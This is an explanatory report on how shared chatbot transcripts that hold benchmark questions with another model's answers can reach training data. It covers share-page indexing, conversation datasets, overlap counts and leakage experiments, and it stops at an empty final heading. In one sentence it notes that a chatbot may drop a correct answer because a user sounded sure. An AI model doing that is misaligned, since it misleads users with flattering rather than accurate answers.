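# Shared chatbot transcripts that carry a stronger model's answers to benchmark questions

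## Benchmarks, leaked questions and what a shared transcript contains

A shared transcript is the ordered record of a user's messages and a chatbot's replies, made public by the user or as part of a dataset. Some shared transcripts open with a question from a benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to compare AI models. When a developer later trains a new model on such a transcript, the model learns from both the test question and another model's answer, often a stronger model's. This may affect the new model's score on that benchmark. No published study appears to trace the whole process from a particular conversation to a changed score, so the evidence comes from experiments on the separate steps.

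### Tests and training

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to grade a model. The score is usually the percentage of questions on which the model's final answer matches the key. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has thousands of multiple-choice questions across 57 academic and professional subjects. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Most keys contain only a letter, phrase or number for each question, but the key to GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, also includes a written derivation of each answer. Keys can contain errors, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

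A language model's training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning comes later and trains the model to imitate replies to example prompts. Developers usually compute the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, on the replies only. A model pretrained on a transcript therefore learns to predict both the user's question and the answer, while a model fine-tuned on it usually learns to produce only the answer, with the question as context.

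Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 illustrates the usual sources of training data: public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Training on synthetic data can be a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers normally distil on purpose, so they pick the teacher, write the prompts and can discard bad answers before training. In a shared transcript, a stranger chose the question, whichever model the chatbot happened to run on answered it, and quite possibly nobody checked the reply. The teacher is still the model that wrote the answers, and the student is the model that is later trained on them and then tested on the benchmark.

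### Leaked questions, with and without answers

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists four ways it happens. A crawler may pick up the benchmark's own files; blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups may repeat the questions; a fine-tuning dataset may include them; and someone may add them deliberately to raise a score. Only the last requires bad intent, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks test what they are meant to test, treats contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. A shared transcript can enter training data by the second route, as a web page, or by the third, as an entry in a collection of conversations.

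In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues gave four public base models (models that have been through pretraining but not the later stages) a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test with their official answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA. One GSM8K output included the worked derivations along with the questions. But the examples printed in the paper follow the order of the test set, so they more likely came from a copy of the benchmark's file than from scattered conversations. The experiment is strong evidence that a base model can absorb questions and answers together, but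 it does not show how many of them came from chatbots.

In question-only leakage, the question appears in training data without an answer. In question-and-answer leakage, it appears with an answer from the key or from a teacher. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often each occurs on the web. They cut test questions from 24 benchmarks into 50-character strings, searched large web collections for them, and counted a question as leaked when at least 80% of its strings turned up. A language model then sorted the matches. In a web crawl from January 2025, 58% of the leaked questions appeared with the correct answer exactly as in the benchmark, and another 6.2% with the correct answer in ordinary prose. For 30.2%, the correct answer was missing. DCLM-baseline, an older and more heavily filtered collection, had the exact answer for 82.6% and no correct answer for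 10.9%. So a leaked question usually comes with an answer. Xu and colleagues list quiz sites, blogs, papers that quote an example, and the benchmark's own sources as causes, but they do not list chatbot conversations.

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination more narrowly, as leaked information that provides a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. Under this definition, training on test questions without the answers generally counts as transductive learning, an established technique in which a model may study the test inputs but never the labels. The paper classes answers written by a model as a noisy form of contamination and calls them "silver" labels, as opposed to the "gold" labels in the answer key. The wider definition is more convenient for transcripts because it also covers pages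 where the teacher's answer is wrong, which give no obvious signal for the right one.

### What is in a transcript

The first part is the pasted question. The user may have copied it word for word or retyped it, and may have added an instruction, such as a request to explain each step. A multiple-choice question may be pasted with or without its options. If the options are included, the teacher may end with a letter, which is useful to a student only if the test later presents the options in the same order. Without the options, the teacher has to write out the answer.

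The teacher's reply follows, and for a test question it normally contains reasoning steps and a final answer. The reply is usually much longer than the question. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected conversations that users had shared from five chatbot services, and found an average of 135 tokens in a user's message and 1,115 in a reply. Those averages cover every kind of use, so they are only a rough guide to exam questions. On Grok and Claude, the shared page can also include a "thinking block", which is text the model produced before its reply. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini pages give the model's version, so a careful collector could tell which teacher wrote the solution.

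A teacher model often restates the problem before solving it, so the question can survive in the reply even after someone deletes the user's message. This is a problem for benchmarks with restricted questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled thousands of replies to GPQA Diamond questions and published the derived numbers without the questions. The raw replies, which include the models' reasoning, are available only on request, on the same terms as GPQA itself. Someone who pastes a GPQA question into a chatbot and posts the link shares the reply without those restrictions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) lists distillation among the indirect routes by which even restricted benchmarks may enter training. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that solution fragments, records of discussions and distilled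 samples can still point to the right answer after a developer has removed the original questions.

Many conversations continue past the first reply. Those that Yan and colleagues collected averaged 4.6 turns. If a user objects to a step, the teacher may correct a mistake, or it may abandon a correct answer because the user sounded sure. Either way, the page then contains two final answers to the same question, usually with nothing to show which is right.

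A shared transcript normally lacks the official answer key, since a person who had it would have less reason to ask the chatbot. It often omits the benchmark's name too, so a developer who searches the training data for "GPQA" will not find the page. It will usually also lack any marker added to the benchmark to help developers find such pages.

### Marker strings

Researchers call such a marker a canary string. It is a long, arbitrary run of characters that should occur only in the benchmark and in documents about it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that every task in BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, contains one. Before training, a developer can drop every document that contains the string. This is an easy form of decontamination, which means finding and removing test material in training data. Outsiders can also ask a finished model to recite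 the string. If it can, its training data probably included documents with the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The canary string is usually stored beside the question in the benchmark's files, outside the question's wording, because it would only be noise to the model being tested. A person who wants help with a problem copies only the problem, which leaves the canary behind. The chatbot has no reason to add one, so to a filter the shared page looks like any other homework conversation. A canary also helps only if developers look for it, and the same post reports that Google does not. A commenter with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models defends that choice, saying that Google searches for the text of the questions themselves,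 which should catch a transcript whether or not it contains a canary.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes three filters, for exact text, near matches and canaries, but acknowledges that rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, stayed in the training data along with official solutions and model-generated answers. On one problem, the model had to find a probability *m*/*n* in lowest terms and report *m* + *n*. It arrived at the wrong fraction, 27903/32768, and then gave the sum of those two numbers as 237. The sum is really 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem, so the model had most likely memorised it. The output doesn't show whether it did so from an official solution, a rephrased question or another model's reply. Anthropic now suggests that people who run public evaluations attach canaries to the models' responses too.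 That would help with researchers' logs, but hardly at all with transcripts in which a student pastes in a single hard problem.

### One question, four training records

Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "A bag holds 3 red and 2 blue balls. Someone draws two without replacement. What is the probability that the colours differ?" The first ball is red with probability 3/5, and 2 of the remaining 4 balls are then blue, so the probability of red then blue is 3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20. Blue then red has the same probability, so the total is 12/20, or 3/5, which matches the answer key.

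A natural mistake for a teacher is to calculate as if the first ball went back into the bag. The second draw is then from 5 balls instead of 4, so each order has probability 6/25 and the answer becomes 12/25. This solution has the same layout as the correct one, and every multiplication in it is correct. The following four records might end up in a student's training data.

| Record | What follows the question | Final answer |
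|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Nothing | None |
| Keyed question | The official answer, without working | 3/5 |
| Correct transcript | Red then blue: 3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20. Blue then red: 2/5 × 3/4 = 6/20. Total: 12/20 | 3/5 |
| Mistaken transcript | Red then blue: 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25. Blue then red: 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25. Total: 12/25 | 12/25 |

The bare question is question-only leakage and the other three are question-and-answer leakage. A student that had memorised the keyed question or the correct transcript would gain the point. One that had memorised the mistaken transcript would lose it, perhaps on a question that it could otherwise have solved, so contamination can lower a score as well as raise it. (If the key itself had said 12/25, the two transcripts would change places.)

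The mistaken transcript is also easy to miscount. Xu and colleagues sorted leaked questions by whether the correct answer was present, so they would presumably have grouped this page with the questions that had no answer. Qin and colleagues counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the answer in the key, so they would have missed a student that recited this page perfectly.

A student that remembers "3/5" and a student that has learned to calculate give the same answer to the original question. Their answers differ if the bag holds 4 red balls instead of 3. The correct method now gives 2 × 4/6 × 2/5 = 8/15. A student that only remembers will still answer 3/5, and one that has learned to repeat the teacher's mistake will answer 4/9.

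A transcript that includes the solution raises two main questions. The first is how much more a student model gains from a correct transcript than from the question alone, and whether it remembers the answer or learns a usable method. The second is what else the student learns from the solution, since a student trained to reproduce a teacher's replies may also adopt the teacher's errors, such as putting the ball back in the bag, and its way of setting out an answer.

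## How shared transcripts reach training data and how many hold test questions

A shared transcript can enter training data as a web page that a crawler collects or as part of a dataset of conversations. The use of these datasets is well documented because several developers have named the ones they trained on. Plenty of evidence also shows that share pages are public and that outsiders have copied them in bulk, but nobody appears to have shown that the web text used for pretraining includes them.

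### Public share pages

When a ChatGPT user shares a conversation, the service creates a unique web address for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents this as a replacement for sending screenshots. A crawler cannot guess the address, so it has to find the link on another page. *DevGPT* (2023) is a dataset built from ChatGPT links that people posted on the code-hosting site GitHub and the forum Hacker News. Yan and colleagues found that people also often post such links on X, Reddit and Discord.

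For a while, OpenAI also let users make a shared conversation visible to search engines. It withdrew the option in the summer of 2025, after Fast Company found thousands of conversations in Google's results. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) quotes the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who called the feature "a short-lived experiment" that made it too easy to share things by accident. He said OpenAI was also working to remove the pages from search results. By then, a researcher had scraped nearly 100,000 of the conversations, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*.

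Removing a page from Google's index does not remove copies saved elsewhere. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that nearly 50,000 conversations had disappeared from the index, while 110,000 were still readable in full in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said that OpenAI had not asked the archive to exclude them and that it would probably agree if asked. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* gave a wider count that included other chatbots. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186* (2025), the Internet Archive had saved many of these pages by June 2024, so they could have been collected for about a year before the press noticed.

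Claude's share pages also drew attention in July 2026, when a Reddit user searched Google for addresses beginning with claude.ai/share and got a long list of other people's conversations. Horne (2026) writes in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* that Anthropic denied giving search engines any list of links, and that Google thought users might have posted the links on social media or forums. The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* reports that the results soon disappeared from Google but stayed longer on Bing and Brave. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* describes an earlier episode, in which Anthropic said that it actively blocked search engines' crawlers. That block partly explains why the pages appeared in search results.

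### What robots.txt and noindex prevent

A website's owner has two common ways to keep pages out of search results. A robots.txt file lists the parts of the site that crawlers should not fetch. A noindex tag comes with the page itself and is an instruction to search engines not to list it. A search engine has to fetch the page to read the tag, so blocking the page in robots.txt can stop the tag from working.

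Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* reports that when the site was checked on July 27, 2026, Claude's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers from share pages, and the pages carried an instruction equivalent to noindex. Google's crawler follows robots.txt, so it could not open the pages to read that instruction. Google can still list a blocked address if it finds a link to the page elsewhere. The Decoder had reported that the pages apparently lacked a noindex tag, and Search Engine Journal could not establish whether Anthropic had added the instruction only after the conversations appeared.

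A crawler that follows robots.txt never collects the text of a blocked page, but a noindex tag only affects search listings, so a crawler gathering training text may still save the page. A Google search is therefore a poor test of whether a conversation could be in a training corpus. Google could list a Claude conversation it never crawled, and other crawlers may still be able to collect a ChatGPT conversation that has dropped out of Google's results.

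Robots.txt is also only a request, which a crawler's operator can ignore. Neither control applies to copies. If a user pastes a question and the chatbot's solution into a forum post, the forum's own rules apply to that text instead.

### From a public page to a training corpus

Most large collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the archive leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. Share pages usually need no login, so they would not be left out for this reason. According to Common Crawl, the October 2026 crawl alone contains 2.16 billion pages. Developers generally filter the archive before training on it.

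Training data quite likely includes some share pages, but nobody appears to have published a count for Common Crawl or any documented pretraining corpus. The reports about Google and the Internet Archive show only that the pages were available for collection.

The largest current collection of shared conversations is probably *sharetrawl*, a dataset that had gathered 244,484 of them from nine chatbot services by September 9, 2026. If all of these were in a single crawl the size of October's, they would make up only about one page in 8,800. But a test question can contaminate the training data even if it appears on just one page.

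Some crawlers may also save the page without the whole conversation. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* opened each page in a real browser. So did Yan and colleagues, whose program sometimes had to click on a Claude page before the model's reasoning appeared. A simpler crawler might miss the reasoning, or even the replies, and save little more than a title.

Another approach is to look for traces of transcripts in what finished models write. The experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* could not have detected them, because it counted only official answers as matches. Its results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, again suggest that the source was the benchmark's own files. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the problems with the official solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of them.

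### Datasets of conversations

Datasets of conversations avoid these obstacles. Someone has already extracted the text and separated the user's messages from the replies, so a developer can use the datasets for supervised fine-tuning with little extra work.

ShareGPT, one of the oldest datasets of shared chatbot transcripts, consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish through the website sharegpt.com. The version that Yan and colleagues examined has 94,145 conversations. ShareGPT supplied the training data for Vicuna, an early open chatbot. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models whose developers published all of the training data. They decided against using ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to the use of their conversations for training. But ShareGPT conversations had already spread to other datasets, so a developer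 can train on questions from them without downloading ShareGPT itself. The Tülu 3 developers therefore also removed part of UltraFeedback, and they avoided HelpSteer2 because it used ShareGPT prompts.

Lambert and colleagues used WildChat instead of ShareGPT. WildChat's creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to release the conversations. The current public version has about 3.2 million conversations, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the replies in 90% of them. Many of the prompts are repetitive, so the number of conversations greatly overstates the number of different questions. The paper's filter for frequently repeated wording reduced about 1.02 million English conversations to 248,000.

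For supervised fine-tuning, Lambert and colleagues used 100,000 conversations with GPT-4, an earlier and smaller part of WildChat. They generally kept replies that came from a frontier model. This is probably the clearest documented case of a student trained on ordinary users' questions together with a stronger teacher's answers. When they trained their 8-billion-parameter model without WildChat, its average score fell from 60.1 to 58.9. The largest drop was on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, from 12.4 to 7.5. The GSM8K score hardly changed, from 76.2 to 75.8. So developers have a good reason to train on real conversations even if they have no interest in the test answers that some of them contain.

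LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models. They come from a website that began as a demonstration of Vicuna and became Chatbot Arena, where the public can try models and compare their answers. Lambert and colleagues examined this dataset but did not train on it. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) collected 200,000 conversations from the same website in which users had uploaded an image. They selected 100,000 conversations with the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on them. As in WildChat, members of the public wrote the prompts, but the researchers could choose which models' answers to train on.

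ShareChat, by Yan and colleagues, is the dataset most directly based on share links. It contains 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, with 102,740 from ChatGPT, 17,305 from Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Gemini and 946 from Claude. The researchers found them by searching the Wayback Machine for URLs in each service's share-link format. Some Grok and Claude pages also show the model's reasoning, which would give a student model more to imitate than the final reply alone.

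The *sharetrawl* dataset extends ShareChat and is updated weekly. Its maintainers took 75,226 links from ShareChat's list and found the rest by searching web archives, GitHub, Reddit, Bluesky and other sites. They date 104,778 of the conversations to 2026, though some may be older because they use the collection date when a conversation has no date of its own. The newest teacher models in the dataset are probably much more capable than those in the older datasets. Access requires approval, and the licence forbids commercial use. No developer appears to have documented training on either ShareChat or *sharetrawl*, but the two datasets show that outsiders can collect and organise scattered share pages with modest effort.

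The maintainers of *sharetrawl* warn that people share conversations that are interesting, impressive, funny or outrageous. A user might publish a chatbot's solution to a famous test question because it was brilliant or because it was badly wrong, so the shared answers could be more or less accurate than its typical answers.

### Conversations that stay with the provider

A company that runs a chatbot already has its users' conversations, so it can train on them without share links or public datasets. Yan and colleagues write that companies typically continue training commercial chatbots on conversation logs and user feedback. A test question that someone pastes into a private chat can therefore reach a later model from the same company, depending on the company's policy and the user's settings.

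Researchers have sent many test questions to chatbots. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers that had used ChatGPT or GPT-4 and estimated that these papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models in the first year after release. The estimate is based on how those papers' researchers accessed the models and on OpenAI's data-use policy, so it measures what OpenAI could have trained on, not what it did train on.

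A leak through a company's own chat logs need not involve a stronger model. The logged reply comes from one of the company's own models, usually an older one than the model in training, so a new model trained on that reply may learn from a weaker predecessor. The company may also discard the reply and keep only the question. A model benefits from a stronger model's worked solutions mainly when the conversation passes from one developer to another, or when a company uses its strongest model to train a smaller one.

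### How many test questions the datasets contain

In this report, coverage means the share of a benchmark's questions that occur in the transcripts a student was trained on. It limits how many answers the student could have memorised from those transcripts. Lambert and colleagues provide the most useful estimates, because they compared several chat datasets with the same set of benchmarks.

A test question counted as overlapping with a conversation if more than half of its tokens lay in runs of eight consecutive tokens that also appeared in that conversation. The search covered only the users' messages, since developers often replace the replies before training.

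The table below gives the results for the conversation datasets. A dash means that the pair is not in their list, which includes only overlaps above 5%.

| Benchmark | What it contains | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat (GPT-4 part) | OpenAssistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic multiple-choice questions | – | 10.3% | – | – |
| AGIEval English | Questions from exams for people | – | 18.7% | – | – |
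| HumanEval | Programming problems | – | 17.7% | – | – |
| GSM8K | School math word problems | – | 8.9% | – | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | – | 10.6% | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 19.1% | 9.2% | – | – |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests | 19.2% | 46.5% | – | 18.3% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | – | 9.4% | – | – |
| JailbreakTrigger | Attempts to get around safety rules | – | 75.0% | 9.0% | – |
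| Do-Anything-Now | Attempts to get around safety rules | – | 90.3% | 54.0% | – |

The highest numbers are the least relevant to copied answers. Do-Anything-Now is a collection of prompts that people had already shared online to get chatbots to break their rules. Users who typed them into Chatbot Arena were probably copying from the same places as the benchmark's creators. AlpacaEval has no ordinary answer key, because a judge model compares each reply with another model's reply. Volunteers wrote the replies in OpenAssistant, so a match there doesn't include a stronger model's answer.

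For the six benchmarks at the top of the table, which have right and wrong answers, the overlap with LMSYS-Chat-1M ranges from 8.9% to 18.7%. A student trained on the whole dataset would have seen that share of each test's questions, which is a lot for a collection that nobody assembled with benchmarks in mind. For HumanEval, the overlap is 17.7%, or 29 of its 164 problems.

This may be partly because people go to Chatbot Arena to test models, and a test question is an obvious thing to try. LMSYS-Chat-1M is also about four times as large as the part of WildChat that Lambert and colleagues examined and more than ten times as large as ShareGPT, so it had more chances to contain any given question. Some users may have pasted in benchmark questions without knowing it, because AGIEval draws on real exams that students also practise with.

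The matching rule flags a math problem in which someone has changed only the numbers, even though the answer to the altered problem will usually be wrong for the original. It also misses questions that a user has thoroughly reworded or translated. The percentages are therefore estimates of the share of test questions that have a close variant in the dataset.

Chou and colleagues found far less overlap in their conversations about images. They used a model to convert each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted two questions as the same if their lists had a similarity of at least 0.8 (identical texts score 1). They found matches for 0.4% of the questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, and 1.3% of those in MMMU-Pro, a harder version. Two other image benchmarks had no matches. The student trained on these conversations scored 43.0%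 on MMMU, while a student trained on the same number of examples from an older dataset scored 27.9%. Overlap of 0.4% could explain only a small part of that difference.

Their count may be too low. People often photograph a homework problem and type only "solve this", which leaves the question inside the image, where a comparison of typed text cannot find it. Elsewhere in their work, Chou and colleagues relied on this habit to identify homework conversations from the image alone. Their count is therefore not enough to conclude that people rarely give chatbots test questions with pictures.

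No newer counts of this kind appear to exist, so the best estimates of coverage come from conversations from 2024 or earlier. ShareChat, *sharetrawl* and the latest version of WildChat all contain conversations with stronger models than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and checking them for questions from current benchmarks such as GPQA would be valuable.

The existing counts also don't measure whether the teacher answered correctly. Lambert and colleagues did not examine the replies, so those behind the 10.3% overlap with MMLU could be mostly right answers, mostly wrong ones or refusals. Votes from Chatbot Arena suggest that errors were common on such questions. Users who compared two models' answers to a homework problem with an image rated both as bad 31% of the time, compared with 11% for requests to describe a picture.

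Many of the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M probably came from weak models. Its 25 models included Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies in ShareGPT, and all of them are far behind current models. But a developer can keep the users' questions and replace the answers. Lambert and colleagues did this with some of their other datasets, using GPT-4o to write new replies where the originals came from a weaker model. If someone did the same with LMSYS-Chat-1M without first removing the test questions, the training data would contain those questions with a much stronger model's solutions.

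## What a model can learn from the question alone

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and pretraining raises the probability of the text in the corpus. If *q* is a benchmark question and *a* is the answer that follows it on a page, the logarithm of the probability of the two together splits into two terms:

log p(*q*, *a*) = log p(*q*) + log p(*a* | *q*)

The first term reflects how well the model predicts the wording of the question, and the second reflects how well it predicts the answer given the question. A page with only the question trains the first term. A benchmark supplies the question and grades the answer, so the score depends on the second term.

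In the example of drawing two balls from a bag, suppose a model initially gives the question's exact wording a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, and memorising the bare question raises this to e⁻⁵. The first term, the question's log-probability, rises by 55, which is a large improvement in the quantity that pretraining optimises. But if the model previously answered 3/5 in 40% of its attempts, nothing on the page trains it to give that answer more often.

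Training on questions alone can still have an indirect effect, because both terms depend on the same parameters. A model trained on thousands of chemistry questions may get better at handling chemical notation or the way examiners phrase things, which could help it answer. The formula doesn't predict the size of this effect, so measuring it requires experiments.

Supervised fine-tuning usually drops the log p(*q*) term, because the loss covers only the replies. Training then optimizes only log p(*a* | *q*), so the model learns nothing from a question without a reply.

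### How researchers classify the two kinds of leak

Studies of contamination often call the question the input and the correct answer the label. Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, distinguish leaks of inputs with labels from leaks of inputs alone, and call the second kind "surely a smaller concern". They worried about researchers who test ChatGPT by sending it benchmark inputs. At the time, OpenAI hired people to write or rank replies to prompts from users. Someone who writes a good reply to a test question has in effect labelled it, so this process could turn a leak of the question into a weaker form of a leak that includes the answer.

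Aiyappa and colleagues looked for signs of such a leak in stance detection, in which a model decides whether a tweet supports or opposes a given target. Another team had already run ChatGPT on a public test set from 2016. On the three targets that both teams tested, the January 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 12.5 points higher on average than that team had reported, and the February version scored 6.1 points higher. Aiyappa and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have improved, so the result is not evidence of a leak.

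Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, counted leaked questions with and without their correct answers for six multiple-choice benchmarks. They searched the web for each question and then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the matching pages. For MMLU, they found 678 questions without the correct answer and 3,399 with it. Across all six benchmarks, 849 of the 6,310 leaked questions, or 13%, lacked the answer. But their search query joined the question to its correct answer, which favours pages that contain both. Xu and colleagues searched for the question text alone and found that the share without the answer was more than twice as high in their 2025 crawl.

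Most models that Li and colleagues tested scored highest on the questions that had leaked with answers. This is weak evidence that the answers raised the scores, because questions that people post with solutions may also be easier or cover more familiar material.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses a similar division. It has a language model compare each question with web search results. The model labels a page an "exact match" if it contains the question and the correct answer, and a "question match" if it contains the question without the correct answer. Two other labels cover pages that contain useful information but not the question, and pages that don't help.

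Both schemes, like the count by Xu and colleagues, would group a transcript containing a wrong answer with questions that leaked without an answer. But a transcript that gives 12/25 instead of 3/5 trains log p(*a* | *q*) just as directly as a correct one. Recording separately whether any answer follows the question and whether that answer matches the key is more useful for predicting what a student will learn.

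### Training with and without the answers

The cleanest way to measure the difference is to train otherwise identical models on each kind of leak. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this by pretraining GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) from scratch on three versions of a 3.3-billion-token corpus. One version had no test data added, one had the test inputs added, and one had the inputs added along with the test prompt and the correct answers. They trained a model on each version with three random seeds.

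| Test | Measure | No test data added | Inputs only | Inputs, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | Accuracy | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | F1 (word overlap with the answer) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, news summaries | ROUGE-1 (word overlap with the summary) | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |

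The inputs alone produced about 30% of the full leak's gain on SQuAD and about half of it on the news summaries. The full leak also taught the model the format of the test prompt, so some of its advantage may have come from the format rather than the answers.

The other two tests are much less informative. On MMLU, all three models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. On SST-2, 55.8% of the examples Jiang and colleagues used were positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three versions. That makes it hard to interpret why the inputs alone seem to have helped more than the full leak on SST-2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the added prompts acted as noise in a task that mostly requires understanding the review.

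A larger experiment used translation, where the sentence to translate corresponds to the question and the reference translation to the answer. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. About 10% of the test examples already occurred in the training data, so they dropped those from the tests. They then continued training from earlier saved copies of each model, adding source sentences from the tests alone, reference translations alone, or both as pairs. Each added example appeared 1, 10 or 100 times.

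Leaking the pairs raised the larger model's BLEU score by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by up to about 9. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Leaking only the source sentences raised the score for some language pairs but not consistently, and extra copies did not help.

Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on translations from the following year, which they had not leaked. When they leaked only one side of each translation pair, the models' scores changed by about the same amount on the leaked and clean tests, so any gain was a general improvement or noise rather than an advantage on the leaked sentences. When they leaked full pairs, the average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked tests than on the clean ones.

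When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the source sentences and their translations as separate texts, scores rose more than with the translations alone, but less than when each sentence was paired with its translation. A benchmark question on one website and its solution on another might have a similar effect, at least if the solution makes clear which problem it solves.

Training on answers without their questions also seems to help little. Palavalli and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 Large on the reference summaries from three test sets, without the documents they summarised. After the same fine-tuning, this model's ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with the reference summaries, were slightly lower on all three than those of a model without the extra pretraining. They also found that other documents and summaries from the same dataset usually helped about as much as those from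 the test set. So part of the benefit of seeing test material comes from practice with that kind of text, which a model can get without any leak.

These experiments support the prediction that a bare question adds much less than a question with its answer, but Kocyigit and colleagues could run only one random seed, and Jiang and colleagues used a very small model. Translation also rewards memorised wording directly, whereas a math problem usually has a short answer that a capable model may be able to work out for itself.

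### When the model supplies its own answers

Questions without answers can raise a score a great deal if a developer has the model label them. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a method called test-time reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The reward would normally come from the answer key. Zuo and colleagues replaced the key with a vote:

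1. The model writes 64 solutions to a test question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct.
3. Solutions that reach this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training updates the model on 32 of the solutions, and later rounds repeat the vote with the updated model.

The table shows accuracy before and after training for four of their models, all small by current standards. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's questions, then tested it on the same questions.

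| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on the three math benchmarks are large for a method that never uses the answer key. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the official answers as the reward, and its accuracy followed almost the same curve as it had without them. In that case, the official answers added very little to what the model could learn from the questions.

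This does not contradict the formula, because the model's own solutions fill in the missing *a* and the reward then trains the model to produce some of them more often. Ordinary pretraining has no such step, so a bare question on a web page will not have this effect by itself. A developer has to set up the training deliberately, but need not know that the questions come from a benchmark. A company that kept its users' prompts, discarded the replies and trained a new model on the prompts in this way could accidentally raise a benchmark score.

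Some of the improvement probably depends little on the particular questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its scores on the others rose too. Solutions also became much shorter. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version's average response fell from 2,339 tokens to 624, with responses cut off at 3,072. The model may partly have learned to avoid unnecessary text and state an answer, which it could have learned equally well from other math problems.

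### When the vote is wrong

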